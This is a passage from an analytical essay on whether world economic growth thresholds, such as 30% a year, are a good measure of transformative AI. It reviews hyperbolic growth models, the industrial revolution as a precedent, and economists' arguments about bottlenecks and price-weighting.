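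The tenfold figure fits better with a different description of the same history. According to Davidson, who uses Roodman's data series, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. A rise from 3% to 30% would be the third such rise, which is the most direct way to compare it with past growth.

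The tenfold step is a convention, however, and the same data also contain fivefold and hundredfold rises. The third step is also overdue. If each step were shorter than the last by the same proportion, the third would have taken about forty years and ended before 1950. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth fell well behind its long-run trend during the twentieth century.

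The size of the industrial revolution depends on what one measures. In the dataset that Newberry prefers, typical population growth rose from 0.1% a year among farmers to 1% after the industrial revolution, a tenfold increase. For output, Hanson, quoted in Econlib's *Nonlinear Think* (2004), puts industrial growth at about 60 times the farming rate and rising toward 150 times. A threshold of ten is therefore at the low end of what "comparable to the industrial revolution" could mean. The ratio is hardly defined for the agricultural revolution, because Newberry's figure for typical growth among hunter-gatherers is zero.

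This comparison treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as distinct events. Roodman shows that on a suitable graph they look like "gentle undulations" around a line of steadily accelerating growth. If that is the better description, there may be no separate jumps to use as a standard.

### Would the rule have recognised the industrial revolution?

The industrial revolution should at least meet a growth threshold modelled on it. Britain is the natural test case because it industrialised first and has the best records.

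Economic historians now think that British growth accelerated less sharply in the late eighteenth century than they once believed. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that total output grew by 1.1% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 2.7% from 1801 to 1831. In 1992 Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley put growth at about 1% in the first period and less than 2% in the second. They estimated that productivity, meaning output for a given quantity of labour, capital and land, grew by about 0.1% a year before 1800 and 0.35% in the following three decades. Growth of total output did not reach about 2.5% a year until the period from 1831 to 1860.

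The new technology was concentrated in industries such as cotton and iron, which were too small to raise national output much until the middle of the nineteenth century. Much of the shift of workers from farms to industry had also happened before 1760. From 1700 to 1870, output per person grew by only 0.48% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 145 years.

Later annual estimates confirm that nineteenth-century growth was unprecedented. Trend growth in total output peaked at well over 2% a year, compared with well below 1% from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. This increase was large, but perhaps only three- or fivefold. If trend growth had been 0.5% beforehand, a tenfold rule would have required 5%, which Britain did not approach during its industrial revolution.

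Definitions of TAI refer to the whole world, so the fairer test uses De Long's world figures. In his unadjusted series, output grew by 0.51% a year between 1700 and 1750. A forecaster in 1750 who defined a transformation as ten times the current growth rate, as Cotra does, would have set the threshold at 5.1%. World growth first reached that level between 1950 and 1955, when it averaged just over 5.1%. This rule therefore dates the transformation to about two centuries after the industrial revolution began. De Long's adjusted series gives the same date.

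The answer changes if the baseline is the average for the whole farming era. Hanson's doubling time of 860 years corresponds to growth of 0.08% a year, so the threshold would be 0.8%, which the world passed in the nineteenth century. This date is more recognisable, but the baseline is an average over thousands of years, whereas the TAI definitions use current growth. Hanson's own dates for the dominance of industry, 1903 and 2020, are similarly late because they mark when the new mode outgrew the old, not when it appeared. The only date in his tables close to the conventional start of the industrial revolution is 1730, which belongs to the term he could not interpret.

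Forecasters use the growth threshold to predict when TAI will arrive as well as to measure its size, but the one well-documented precedent, the industrial revolution, suggests that growth could cross the threshold long after the decisive changes. Muehlhauser judges that the outcome may have been settled by 1810, which would make the date given by world growth about 140 years too late to be useful. Defenders of the threshold can reply that it was meant only to measure how large a transformation is. The industrial revolution did eventually meet the threshold, and AI might spread much faster than steam did.

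Hanson thought a new growth mode might be visible before it affected total output, as something in the old economy already growing at the rate the whole economy would later reach. His example was the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. World output still took about a century to double then, and in his data it reached the journals' growth rate only after 1950. Journals would have been a much earlier sign of the new mode than output, but in 1750 nobody had a reason to choose them over anything else that was growing fast.

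## Hyperbolic growth models: output as the variable that links AI to economic theory

The main rival to Hanson's account of economic history holds that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. This one rule replaces his growth modes and is meant to cover farming, industry and everything since. It matters to AI forecasters, even though its curves implausibly reach infinity at a finite date, because economists have a theory of why growth might behave this way, and advanced AI has a specific role in that theory.

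### A curve that reaches infinity

Let y be world output and t the time in years. The rule is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B, so B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, for example from 3% to 4.4%. A negative B would mean that growth slows as the economy gets larger. At B = −1, the economy adds the same amount every year.

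Growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero. Starting from output y₀, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The quantity in brackets shrinks steadily as time passes. Output is that quantity raised to a negative power, so output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Today's growth rate g equals s·y₀^B, which simplifies the result to

years until infinity = 1/(B·g)

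A forecaster therefore needs only B and the current growth rate to calculate when output is predicted to become infinite. With B = 0.55 and growth of 3%, the predicted date is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, away. The formula holds at every point on the curve, so growth passes 30% about 1/(0.55 × 0.30), or six years, before that date.

| Years from now | Years left | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) |
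|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 3% | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 42 | 18 | 10% | 9 |
| 52 | 9 | 20% | 31 |
| 55 | 6 | 30% | 66 |
| 59 | 2 | 100% | 590 |

If output grew at a steady 3% a year, it would be only about five times today's level after 55 years. But someone living through the first thirty years of the hyperbolic curve might mistake them for an unusually long boom, since the world economy grew by more than 6% in 1973, according to Roodman's data.

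In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population. They pointed out that exponential growth assumes contact between people has no effect on the growth rate. If two villages each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1%. But people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions, so the size of a population ought to affect its growth rate.

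Their curve matched two thousand years of population estimates and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In an essay for Coefficient Giving, Roodman takes the choice of day as a sign that they were joking. The date is now weeks away, and the population is far below the curve. The curve went wrong within a decade, as population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, eight years after the paper appeared, and had halved by 2020.

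### Roodman's model and the year 2047

Roodman's paper is dated June 2020, though he posted it to arXiv only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, which is 28 years after the last observation rather than 61, because his fitted curve implies much faster growth than the world actually has. With his values for s and B and the 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, g = s·y^B gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. At 7%, the formula puts infinite output about 25 years away, and the randomness in his full model makes the median slightly later.

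In the 1960s, the world economy grew by 5% a year, while this curve gives about 2.5% for the output of that decade. Growth fell below the curve around 1980. By the 2010s it was 3.6%, while the curve gives about 6.5%.

Roodman's model forecasts growth from the level of output alone, so a run of slow years doesn't directly lower its forecast for the following year. If the curve instead starts from the growth observed in 2019, with the same B, the date when output becomes infinite moves to about 2081 and the date when growth reaches 30% moves to about 2075. Whether to use these dates or the model's original ones depends on whether the recent shortfall in growth is temporary or lasting.

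The paper gives some evidence that it is lasting. When Roodman stops his data in 2000, the median predicted date for output to become infinite is 2031. When he includes data up to 2019, the median is 2047, so adding 19 years of data moves the date back by 16 years.

Roodman's main technical contribution is his treatment of chance. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated deviations from it as error. Roodman adds a random shock to growth at every instant, and each shock changes output and therefore all later growth. A plague can delay later growth, for example, and an early invention can hasten it. When he runs the fitted model repeatedly from 10,000 BCE, growth takes off by 3000 BCE in one simulated history and still has not taken off by 5000 CE in others.

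He fitted this model to 35 observations, using one figure per decade after 1950. The estimate of B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which puts it eleven standard errors above zero, and a model of constant growth fits much worse. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

In Roodman's model, starting from 2019, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, even though he had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible instead of inevitable. The 95% range for the date of the explosion is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

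These ranges assume the model's form is correct, and reasonable changes to the inputs can move the result well outside them. With annual figures after 1950, the median date at which the model reaches infinity is 2073. With population in place of output, it is 2175. With De Long's output series, which stops in 2000, it is 2022. If the data begin in one million BCE, the model implies a 98% chance that early humans would never have taken off.

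The model also fits badly from 1820 to 1913 and since 1990. When Roodman uses only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though he refits the model each time with the data then available. The four observations since 1990 are all low in the simulated range. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered evenly, so long runs in one direction suggest that it is missing something. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

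He doesn't expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and natural resources are limited. The simple curve ignores all of this. To see how much it matters, he simulated an economy with several inputs, including a stock of natural resources that production uses up. Output took off as before, but production then exhausted the resources and output fell to zero.

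In another pair of simulations, Roodman changed only the starting amounts of technology, capital and skills, by about 0.3%. The economy that started with slightly more exploded around 1800, and the other declined. He therefore treats the infinities as "a sign of instability in the human trajectory", which could lead to a collapse as well as a boom. This conclusion is weaker than a predicted date for an explosion, but the evidence supports it better.

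### More people, more ideas

The equation describes growth that rises with size but doesn't explain it. Michael Kremer's 1993 explanation builds on Paul Romer's work on technology and starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. If the world doubled its workers and factories, the new factories could use the existing designs, so output would double without any new ideas. If the designs also improved, output would more than double.

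For most of history, output and population grew in a feedback loop. Extra output mainly fed extra people, some of those people had new ideas, and those ideas raised output further.

In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of every input, including technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles each input. Twice the workers and equipment, used twice as efficiently, produce four units. Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input grows by four units, from two to six, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

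Davidson reports that Kremer also tested the idea by comparing five regions that had been isolated from each other. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. If population had nothing to do with technology, the two orders would match by chance only one time in 120. This is striking evidence for a sample of five, though it depends on estimates of population twelve thousand years ago.

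In developed countries the loop broke in about 1880, when birth rates began to fall even though incomes were rising. Extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Davidson argues that this is why growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since 1900. On his account, steady growth in the twentieth century is consistent with the theory, which predicts acceleration only while extra output leads to population growth.

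The break came later for the world as a whole. In Roodman's data, output grew fastest in the 1960s, the decade when population growth peaked. That fits the theory, although the spread of existing technology to poorer countries probably also contributed.

A condition in Roodman's paper shows how much this one link can matter. In his illustrative economy, output depends on technology and on four other inputs, each raised to a power: 0.3 for capital, 0.3 for the number of people, 0.3 for their skills, and 0.1 for natural resources, whose quantity is fixed. The economy improves its technology by spending part of its output on research. A number φ describes how the return on that spending changes as technology advances. The return stays the same if φ is zero, but falls to an eighth each time technology doubles if φ is −3.

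Leaving out some smaller effects of technology on births and education, growth keeps accelerating if

(combined power of the inputs that grow with output) + 1/(1 − φ) > 1

where the first term excludes technology. Adapting a method by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Roodman estimates φ at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. When capital, people and skills all grow with output, the sum is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, and growth accelerates. When the number of people no longer depends on output, the sum is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. Growth can then continue only as fast as the growth of the population allows.

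Davidson claims that AI could repair the broken link. Ordinary machines can't do this because they need people to work with them, and a second tractor is of little use to a farmer who can drive only one. If AI systems could replace workers, an economy could invest its output in building more AI systems, much as growing more food once let it support more people. In Roodman's example, these systems would restore the missing 0.3 and bring the sum back to 1.15. The loop would then run from ideas to output to AI systems and back to ideas.

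Davidson finds the same result in models that economists designed for the modern period. These models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. The degree of substitution matters because a few tasks that still need people could hold back the whole economy.

The argument also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the powers above, losing the link between output and population stops the acceleration only if φ is between −9 and −1.5. If φ is higher, growth accelerates anyway, and if it is lower, growth would never have accelerated. The American estimate of −3 is inside this range, but Roodman's fit to the last twelve thousand years implies a φ of about 0.2. At that value, growth should have kept accelerating after birth rates fell. Davidson's explanation of the twentieth century therefore requires ideas to have become harder to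 find much faster than the long-run data suggest.

### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution but disputes that this continued a much older trend. He thinks a single change from slow to fast growth, which he calls a phase transition, fits the evidence at least as well.

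His main objection is that the early data are too poor to show a trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favoured the view that growth had accelerated continuously, agreed that the case for this view before 1500 was sensitive to errors in the estimate for 1 CE.

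In Roodman's population series, the acceleration in growth before 1500 depends on the estimate for 1 CE. The series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500, so annual growth rises from 0.037% in the first period to 0.064% in the second. If the true figure for 1 CE were 50% higher, growth would instead fall slightly, from 0.041% to 0.037%. The database Roodman uses to judge the reliability of his figures gives an uncertainty of 75% for that date.

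Roodman tested his result against errors in the data by raising or lowering all the figures, with the largest changes to the oldest ones, and got values of B between 0.49 and 0.62. But this test covers the whole series, including the industrial revolution, when everyone agrees that growth rose. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population data that stopped in 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. The earlier data are therefore compatible with both constant growth and something close to Roodman's curve.

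Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains from a region to estimate how its population changed. These studies often show population surges in different regions and millennia, and the researchers usually link each surge to the start of intensive farming there. Adding many such surges together could produce a smooth curve for world population even if no region grew smoothly. Christiano replied that a smooth process with random noise can produce similar surges, and he doubted that radiocarbon dates could track population while people's way of life was changing. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data were useless for settling the question.

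Roodman called the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of the document and was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. His strongest criticism was of the hypothesis Garfinkel was testing, that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). A curve with any B above zero still reaches infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out such a curve. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the better hypothesis to test and that his draft had confused the two in places. The evidence for B > 0 is still missing, however, because his range for the years before 1700 includes zero.

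With so little data, both sides relied partly on general arguments. Christiano thought one continuous process was a simpler assumption than several unexplained changes. Garfinkel found it hard to believe that population size could explain so much. China had perhaps thirty times Britain's population in the early industrial period, yet historians usually credit China with negligible technological progress in that period. South Korea's economy has for long periods grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, for reasons that have nothing to do with population size. He also suggested that, if the theory were right, a world with as many hunter-gatherers as there are people today should soon have been innovating faster than we do, though he admitted that this stretched the theory unfairly.

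Roodman answered that economists' definition of technology includes institutions and culture, which more people and societies could also improve faster. This broad definition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since almost any cause of growth can count as technology.

The dispute has less effect on forecasts than one might expect. Garfinkel pointed out that if growth has jumped twice, a forecaster with no other information should give more than a 50% chance that it will jump at least once more. The two views differ more about timing. A hyperbolic curve ties the next acceleration to the level of output, so it gives a date, while a history of separate transitions gives only a rough idea of when another might come. Christiano thought the history of growth supported "maybe, maybe not", but he still considered that a large change from assuming the future will resemble the recent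 past.

### Growth economics as a check on AI forecasts

Cotra had defined transformative AI by world output, so Davidson could test her forecast against research unrelated to computers. The most direct evidence against the forecast was a survey in which every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because the organisers had shown the experts growth figures for the twentieth century but not for earlier periods, and had not asked about outcomes with a probability below 10%. The experts also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

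He then looked for a theory that would justify expecting steady growth, and found this surprisingly difficult. In most models meant to explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it either keeps accelerating or dies away. He put about 75% probability on the explanation that ideas have been getting harder to find while the number of researchers has grown exponentially, so the two effects cancel out.

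Roodman is less convinced by explanations based on population. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a similar pace throughout.

If Davidson's preferred explanation is right, economic growth should decline over the rest of this century rather than hold steady. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, so the number of researchers should grow more slowly. If AI can replace the researchers, however, the same theory predicts explosive growth. Davidson therefore found both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

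Davidson did not treat economics as confirming Cotra's forecast, and the agreement between Roodman's and Cotra's dates is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Roodman's model, which used ancient output, has a median date of 2043 for 30% growth. Cotra's original median for transformative AI, which used the cost of computing, was about 2050. But Roodman's date depends on the old feedback loop still working, and Davidson thinks such models are reliable only when it does. If the loop needs AI to restart it, the date depends on when that AI arrives, which we cannot infer from the history of output.

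Growth is a mechanism-neutral measure, but the theoretical reason for expecting such fast growth applies to only one mechanism, AI that substitutes for human labour. Drexler's collection of narrow services would qualify if it covered nearly all the work that people do. An AI that tripled every scientist's productivity but still needed the scientists would not qualify. It would raise growth for a while, but the sum in Roodman's example would stay at 0.85, and growth would eventually return to the rate that population allowed. The claim that a different kind of AI could produce 30% growth needs a separate argument.

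## When AI's effects and output growth come apart

Forecasters use world output as a proxy for how much AI changes the world, which is harder to measure. A good proxy moves when the thing it stands for moves, and only then. Davidson's feedback argument, in which output funds more AI workers who raise output further, is a reason to expect AI and growth to rise together, but it applies only if AI can replace nearly all human labour. An AI that replaced most human labour, but not nearly all of it, could change working life completely without bringing growth near 30%. Growth figures can also mislead about the size of a change, because they weight goods by price and AI could make many goods almost free.

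### A ceiling on output

Suppose an economy needs some tasks that AI can do and others that only people can do. The AI tasks have a weight of 0.8 and the human tasks 0.2, and at first the economy performs one unit of each. When the AI tasks become cheap, the rise in output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of task can replace the other. An elasticity below 1 means the two kinds mostly complement each other. For example, a hospital with free, instant diagnosis can operate on more patients only if it finds more surgeons.

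With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (0.8/A + 0.2/H)

where A is the quantity of AI tasks and H the quantity of human tasks. (This is the CES formula that Hanson fitted to economic history, with weights added and the power set to −1.) The table keeps H at 1 and increases A.

| AI tasks performed | Output | Share of spending that goes to human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 33% |
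| 10 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% |

The human tasks are a bottleneck because they stay slow or costly, which limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Here the limit is five times the starting level. The first tenfold increase in AI tasks produces most of the gain, and unlimited AI improvement after that raises output by only another 40%.

Whether this economy passes a growth test depends on how long the change takes. A fivefold rise is about 8% a year over 20 years, or about 38% a year over five. The technology and the final economy are the same in both cases, but only the faster rise meets a threshold of 30% a year, which requires the change to happen within about six years. Law, the supply of chips and the time firms need to reorganise would all affect how long it takes.

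The ceiling of five assumes that people who lose their work to AI do not move into the tasks that only people can do. If they all moved, and did the new work equally well, there would be five times as many people on the human tasks and the ceiling would rise to 25. Reaching it would mean growth of 17% a year over 20 years, or 31% over 12. Retraining accountants as nurses takes time, and some would not be good at the work, so the realistic ceiling is probably between 5 and 25.

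### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the most systematic review of such arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that output rises a hundredfold if people and other resources move freely, AI automates all but 10% of tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. They consider 0.5 fairly cautious because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States run from about 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates describe today's economy, and the tasks left after AI had automated the rest might be harder to replace. With an elasticity of one third and a quarter of all tasks left to people, their formula gives an eightfold rise in output, which exceeds 30% growth a year only if it takes less than eight years.

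The calculation also assumes an unlimited supply of AI for the tasks it can do. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the world's computing hardware when they wrote could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Firms would have to build far more chips before the ceiling mattered.

Their review covers nine reasons why AI that can replace human labour might not cause explosive growth. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by 30%, so a rapid recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

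| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The gains would tempt governments to defect | Unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Energy use could first rise about a thousandfold | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | The last tasks to be automated add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI too unreliable to work unsupervised | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people | Unlikely |
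| Statistics that miss the growth | Official estimates have shown little systematic bias | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without faster research | Very unlikely |
| A preference for human-made goods | Such goods are too small a share of the economy | Very unlikely |
| No acceleration from computers or electricity | Neither could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
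| Physical limits | They are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless conclude that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, given near-complete automation. Nine objections can be strong together even if each is weak. If, for instance, each of the first five had a 10% chance of succeeding, each of the last four had a 3% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none succeeded would be about 52%. Erdil and Besiroglu do not think they are independent, since several depend on the same elasticity and would tend to succeed or fail together. This makes it more likely that all of them fail. However, growth models may stop working in an economy so unlike any that economists have observed.

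In their introduction, they give roughly even odds to a stronger claim, that widespread automation and then explosive growth will both happen by 2100. The two estimates are compatible only if automation on that scale is almost certain this century, and they do not argue in the paper that it is.

The reply about slow automation raises a problem for using growth to measure transformative AI. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year and makes them free, people move to the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If f is the fraction of tasks still left to people, output is proportional to 1/f². Automation then adds 2% to output in the first year, 4% in the year after half the tasks have been automated, and 11% when a fifth remain. It adds 30% in a year only when 8% of tasks remain. A forecaster watching for 30% growth would therefore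 wait about ninety years to call AI transformative, even though it had been automating tasks at a steady pace the whole time.

Charles Jones and Tonetti get a less dramatic result from a model fitted to the history of automation. Growth accelerates, but very slowly, because people improve slowly at the tasks they keep, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". They agree with Erdil and Besiroglu that the remaining human tasks matter greatly, but the two pairs disagree about how soon machines would take over the last of them. The elasticity of substitution cannot settle that disagreement.

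### Benjamin Jones and Davidson on bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report in 2021 and thought that 30% growth was very unlikely. He objected first to Davidson's use of the earlier tenfold rise in growth as a precedent, because the ratio depends on a poorly known ancient growth rate and would be infinite if that rate were zero. He thought the rise of about three percentage points was a more reliable precedent. Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient rate, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

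Jones put more weight on bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Such productivity made food cheap, and agriculture's share of the economy fell from about half to a couple of percent, so further improvements in farming now add very little to output. Computing has followed a similar course. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet American productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed.

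He also doubted that automating a task would let people have much more of what it provides. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more cars would not get anyone across town faster and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would require a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one takes experiments as well as ideas. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test its theory, it would have to wait for builders to build it. Owners of existing equipment and members of threatened professions would also lobby against the change.

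Davidson replied that output could rise a long way before bottlenecks limited it. AI experts in medicine, law, teaching and engineering could advise anyone with a telephone, and where the law required a qualified human, that person could approve the AI's work. He also noted that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods a year, about a hundred times average world income. Bringing everyone up to that level would take 18 years at 30% growth and would not require any new kinds of goods. Jones answered that this was a different argument. Poor countries often fail to adopt available technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he had not seen an explanation of how AI would fix those problems.

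Jones calculated that, because of the bottleneck, income would rise by only 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Davidson, using what he understood to be a standard value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, got a fourfold rise. If nobody changes jobs, these results correspond to elasticities of about 0.37 and 0.67, so a modest difference in one uncertain number separates a 50% rise from a quadrupling. Over ten years, the two results amount to growth of 4% and 15% a year. Neither would count as transformative on Cotra's definition, even though AI would be doing half the work in the economy.

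Jones found 30% growth easier to believe if it lasted only about a decade. The numerical definitions of TAI specify how fast output must grow but not for how long. A one-off rise in output, such as the fivefold one above, can therefore meet them for a few years and then end. AI that permanently doubled the growth rate would never meet them, even though it would eventually make people far richer.

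### Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest prominent forecast is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI will raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. (Total factor productivity is output for given quantities of labour and capital.) He gets this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. This shortcut, a version of Hulten's theorem, works well when the savings are small.

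He uses other researchers' estimates for each step. AI could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and firms could profitably use it for 23% of those, a figure from a study of computer vision. In two experiments, chatbots and similar tools cut labour costs by an average of 27%, which he converts to 14.4% of total costs by allowing for equipment and other expenses. Multiplying the three (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144) gives a productivity gain of 0.66%. Allowing for the investment that would follow, he expects output to rise by about 1% over the decade. He then lowers the productivity estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and he expects AI to do less well where success is hard to define.

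Most of these inputs describe the AI tools of 2023, so better systems would raise them. But the estimate would stay low even if the systems improved a great deal, mainly because it assumes that AI affects only 20% of tasks. If firms could profitably use AI for all of those tasks, and it eliminated the labour cost entirely, the same multiplication would give about 11% over ten years, or roughly 1% a year. The calculation doesn't cover an AI able to do nearly all tasks.

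Acemoglu also leaves out AI that changes how science works, because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on that possibility. Their forecasts conflict much less than the difference in their numbers suggests, because Acemoglu considers a decade of better software, while Davidson considers a century in which AI might replace researchers.

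Some forecasts fall in between. Acemoglu cites an AGI scenario by Korinek and Suh in which output doubles in ten years (about 7% growth a year) and a more aggressive one in which it quadruples (about 15%). An AI able to do essentially every human task could therefore arrive, and have the effects predicted by economists who take it seriously, without annual growth reaching 20%.

### Goods that become too cheap to count

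Bottlenecks limit output itself, but there is a separate difficulty in how statisticians add it up, because they give each good a weight that depends on its price. When a good becomes much cheaper, its weight tends to fall unless people buy so much more of it that they spend as much as before.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, illustrates this with an economy that produces only apples and brass. In the first year, people buy three units of each at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the first year's prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of three. At the second year's prices, the same quantities give a rise from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of only 1.36.

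Wentworth argues that growth figures mainly track the goods that technology has changed least. His laptop, smartphone and internet connection would have cost many times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all, yet American output has officially risen only about sixfold since then. He expects the same after a sudden leap in AI, because some goods, perhaps paintings by old masters, would remain expensive, and their growth would dominate the growth figures.

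He acknowledges that American statisticians now update prices continually instead of using one fixed year's prices, but he thinks this makes little difference over long periods. Updating matters more for a sudden leap than he allows. In the two-task economy above, a tenfold increase in AI tasks raises output 8.2-fold at the old prices and 1.35-fold at the new ones. Updating the prices at every step gives a 3.6-fold increase, the figure in the table. If that happened within a few years, the growth figures would not look smooth. The AI tasks lose weight because they become abundant, but they make most of their contribution to growth while their weight is falling.

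Several commenters on Wentworth's essay thought that output measures correctly ignore goods that have become very cheap. One gave the example of wine made in 2058. Its price is infinite now, because nobody can buy it yet, and will fall to the price of an ordinary bottle in 2058. No one would call this a revolution, because the new wine will be hardly more useful than the old. A collapse in price shows how much easier a good has become to make, and a good can become trillions of times easier to make without becoming trillions of times more valuable.

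Another commenter imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. Its effect on measured growth would depend on its price, even though the health benefit would be the same. The pill would add a great deal to growth if it went on sale at a very high price and became cheaper over time. If its makers sold it for almost nothing from the first day, it would add very little and might even reduce output, because people would need fewer doctors.

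### Full automation without fast growth

Something can be a bottleneck even if AI can do it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that measured growth could stay moderate even if machines did everything, because they might also invent new goods whose output grows more slowly. Growth in consumption is the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Introducing a good whose output grows slowly can therefore lower the average while making people better off.

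In his example, people at first consume only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so they spend more and more of their money on music. Once they spend equally on the two, output growth is 3%, and it eventually approaches 1%. They still have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and the music too.

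Perfect statistics would give the same result, because it depends on non-homothetic preferences, meaning that people divide their spending differently as they become richer. The share spent on calories, for example, falls from most of a starving person's money to almost none of a billionaire's. If people divided their spending in the same way at given prices, whatever their income, growth would match the rise in how well off they were. Erdil and Besiroglu assume something of this kind when they derive an exact match between output and consumers' satisfaction, so their derivation does not answer Trammell's objection.

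Trammell also constructs a more extreme case, based loosely on books. Each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* more or less have, but by then people have moved on to newer goods that are still scarce. The supply of every individual good grows without limit, yet the growth rate of total output never changes.

The argument requires output of new goods to grow more slowly than output of old ones, and Trammell gives two reasons why it might. Spreading research over more goods leaves less for each, and producers who learn by doing improve slowly while they make few units. Neither reason is certain to hold after full automation, and Trammell takes the case for explosive growth seriously. If robots could build everything, including more robots, output could grow as fast as the robots could copy themselves. Some animals, such as octopuses, can multiply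 250,000-fold in a year, so he thinks robots could in principle multiply at least as fast.

Trammell's estimates are correspondingly wide. In a fully automated world, he gives a 50% chance that growth peaks between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it peaks lower. He also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company, holds growth below ten times today's rate before full automation arrives. Together, these estimates imply a chance of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4), or one half, that growth never exceeds the tenfold threshold in Cotra's definition.

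People want some of the things that would slow measured growth. Trammell observes that banning the rental of beaches, or human labour, could remove a bottleneck and make measured output grow explosively, even though the ban would leave people worse off.

Measuring output at old prices would not solve the problem. Wentworth suggests that output at 1960 prices is roughly the right guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell has replied with a counterexample. Suppose that next year caviar becomes very cheap to make and someone builds a car that runs on it. People would then use enormous amounts of caviar, and output at this year's prices might soar, but the world would look much the same except for the fuel in its cars. Growth would overstate the change in this case, whereas in the string quartet example it misses a real improvement.

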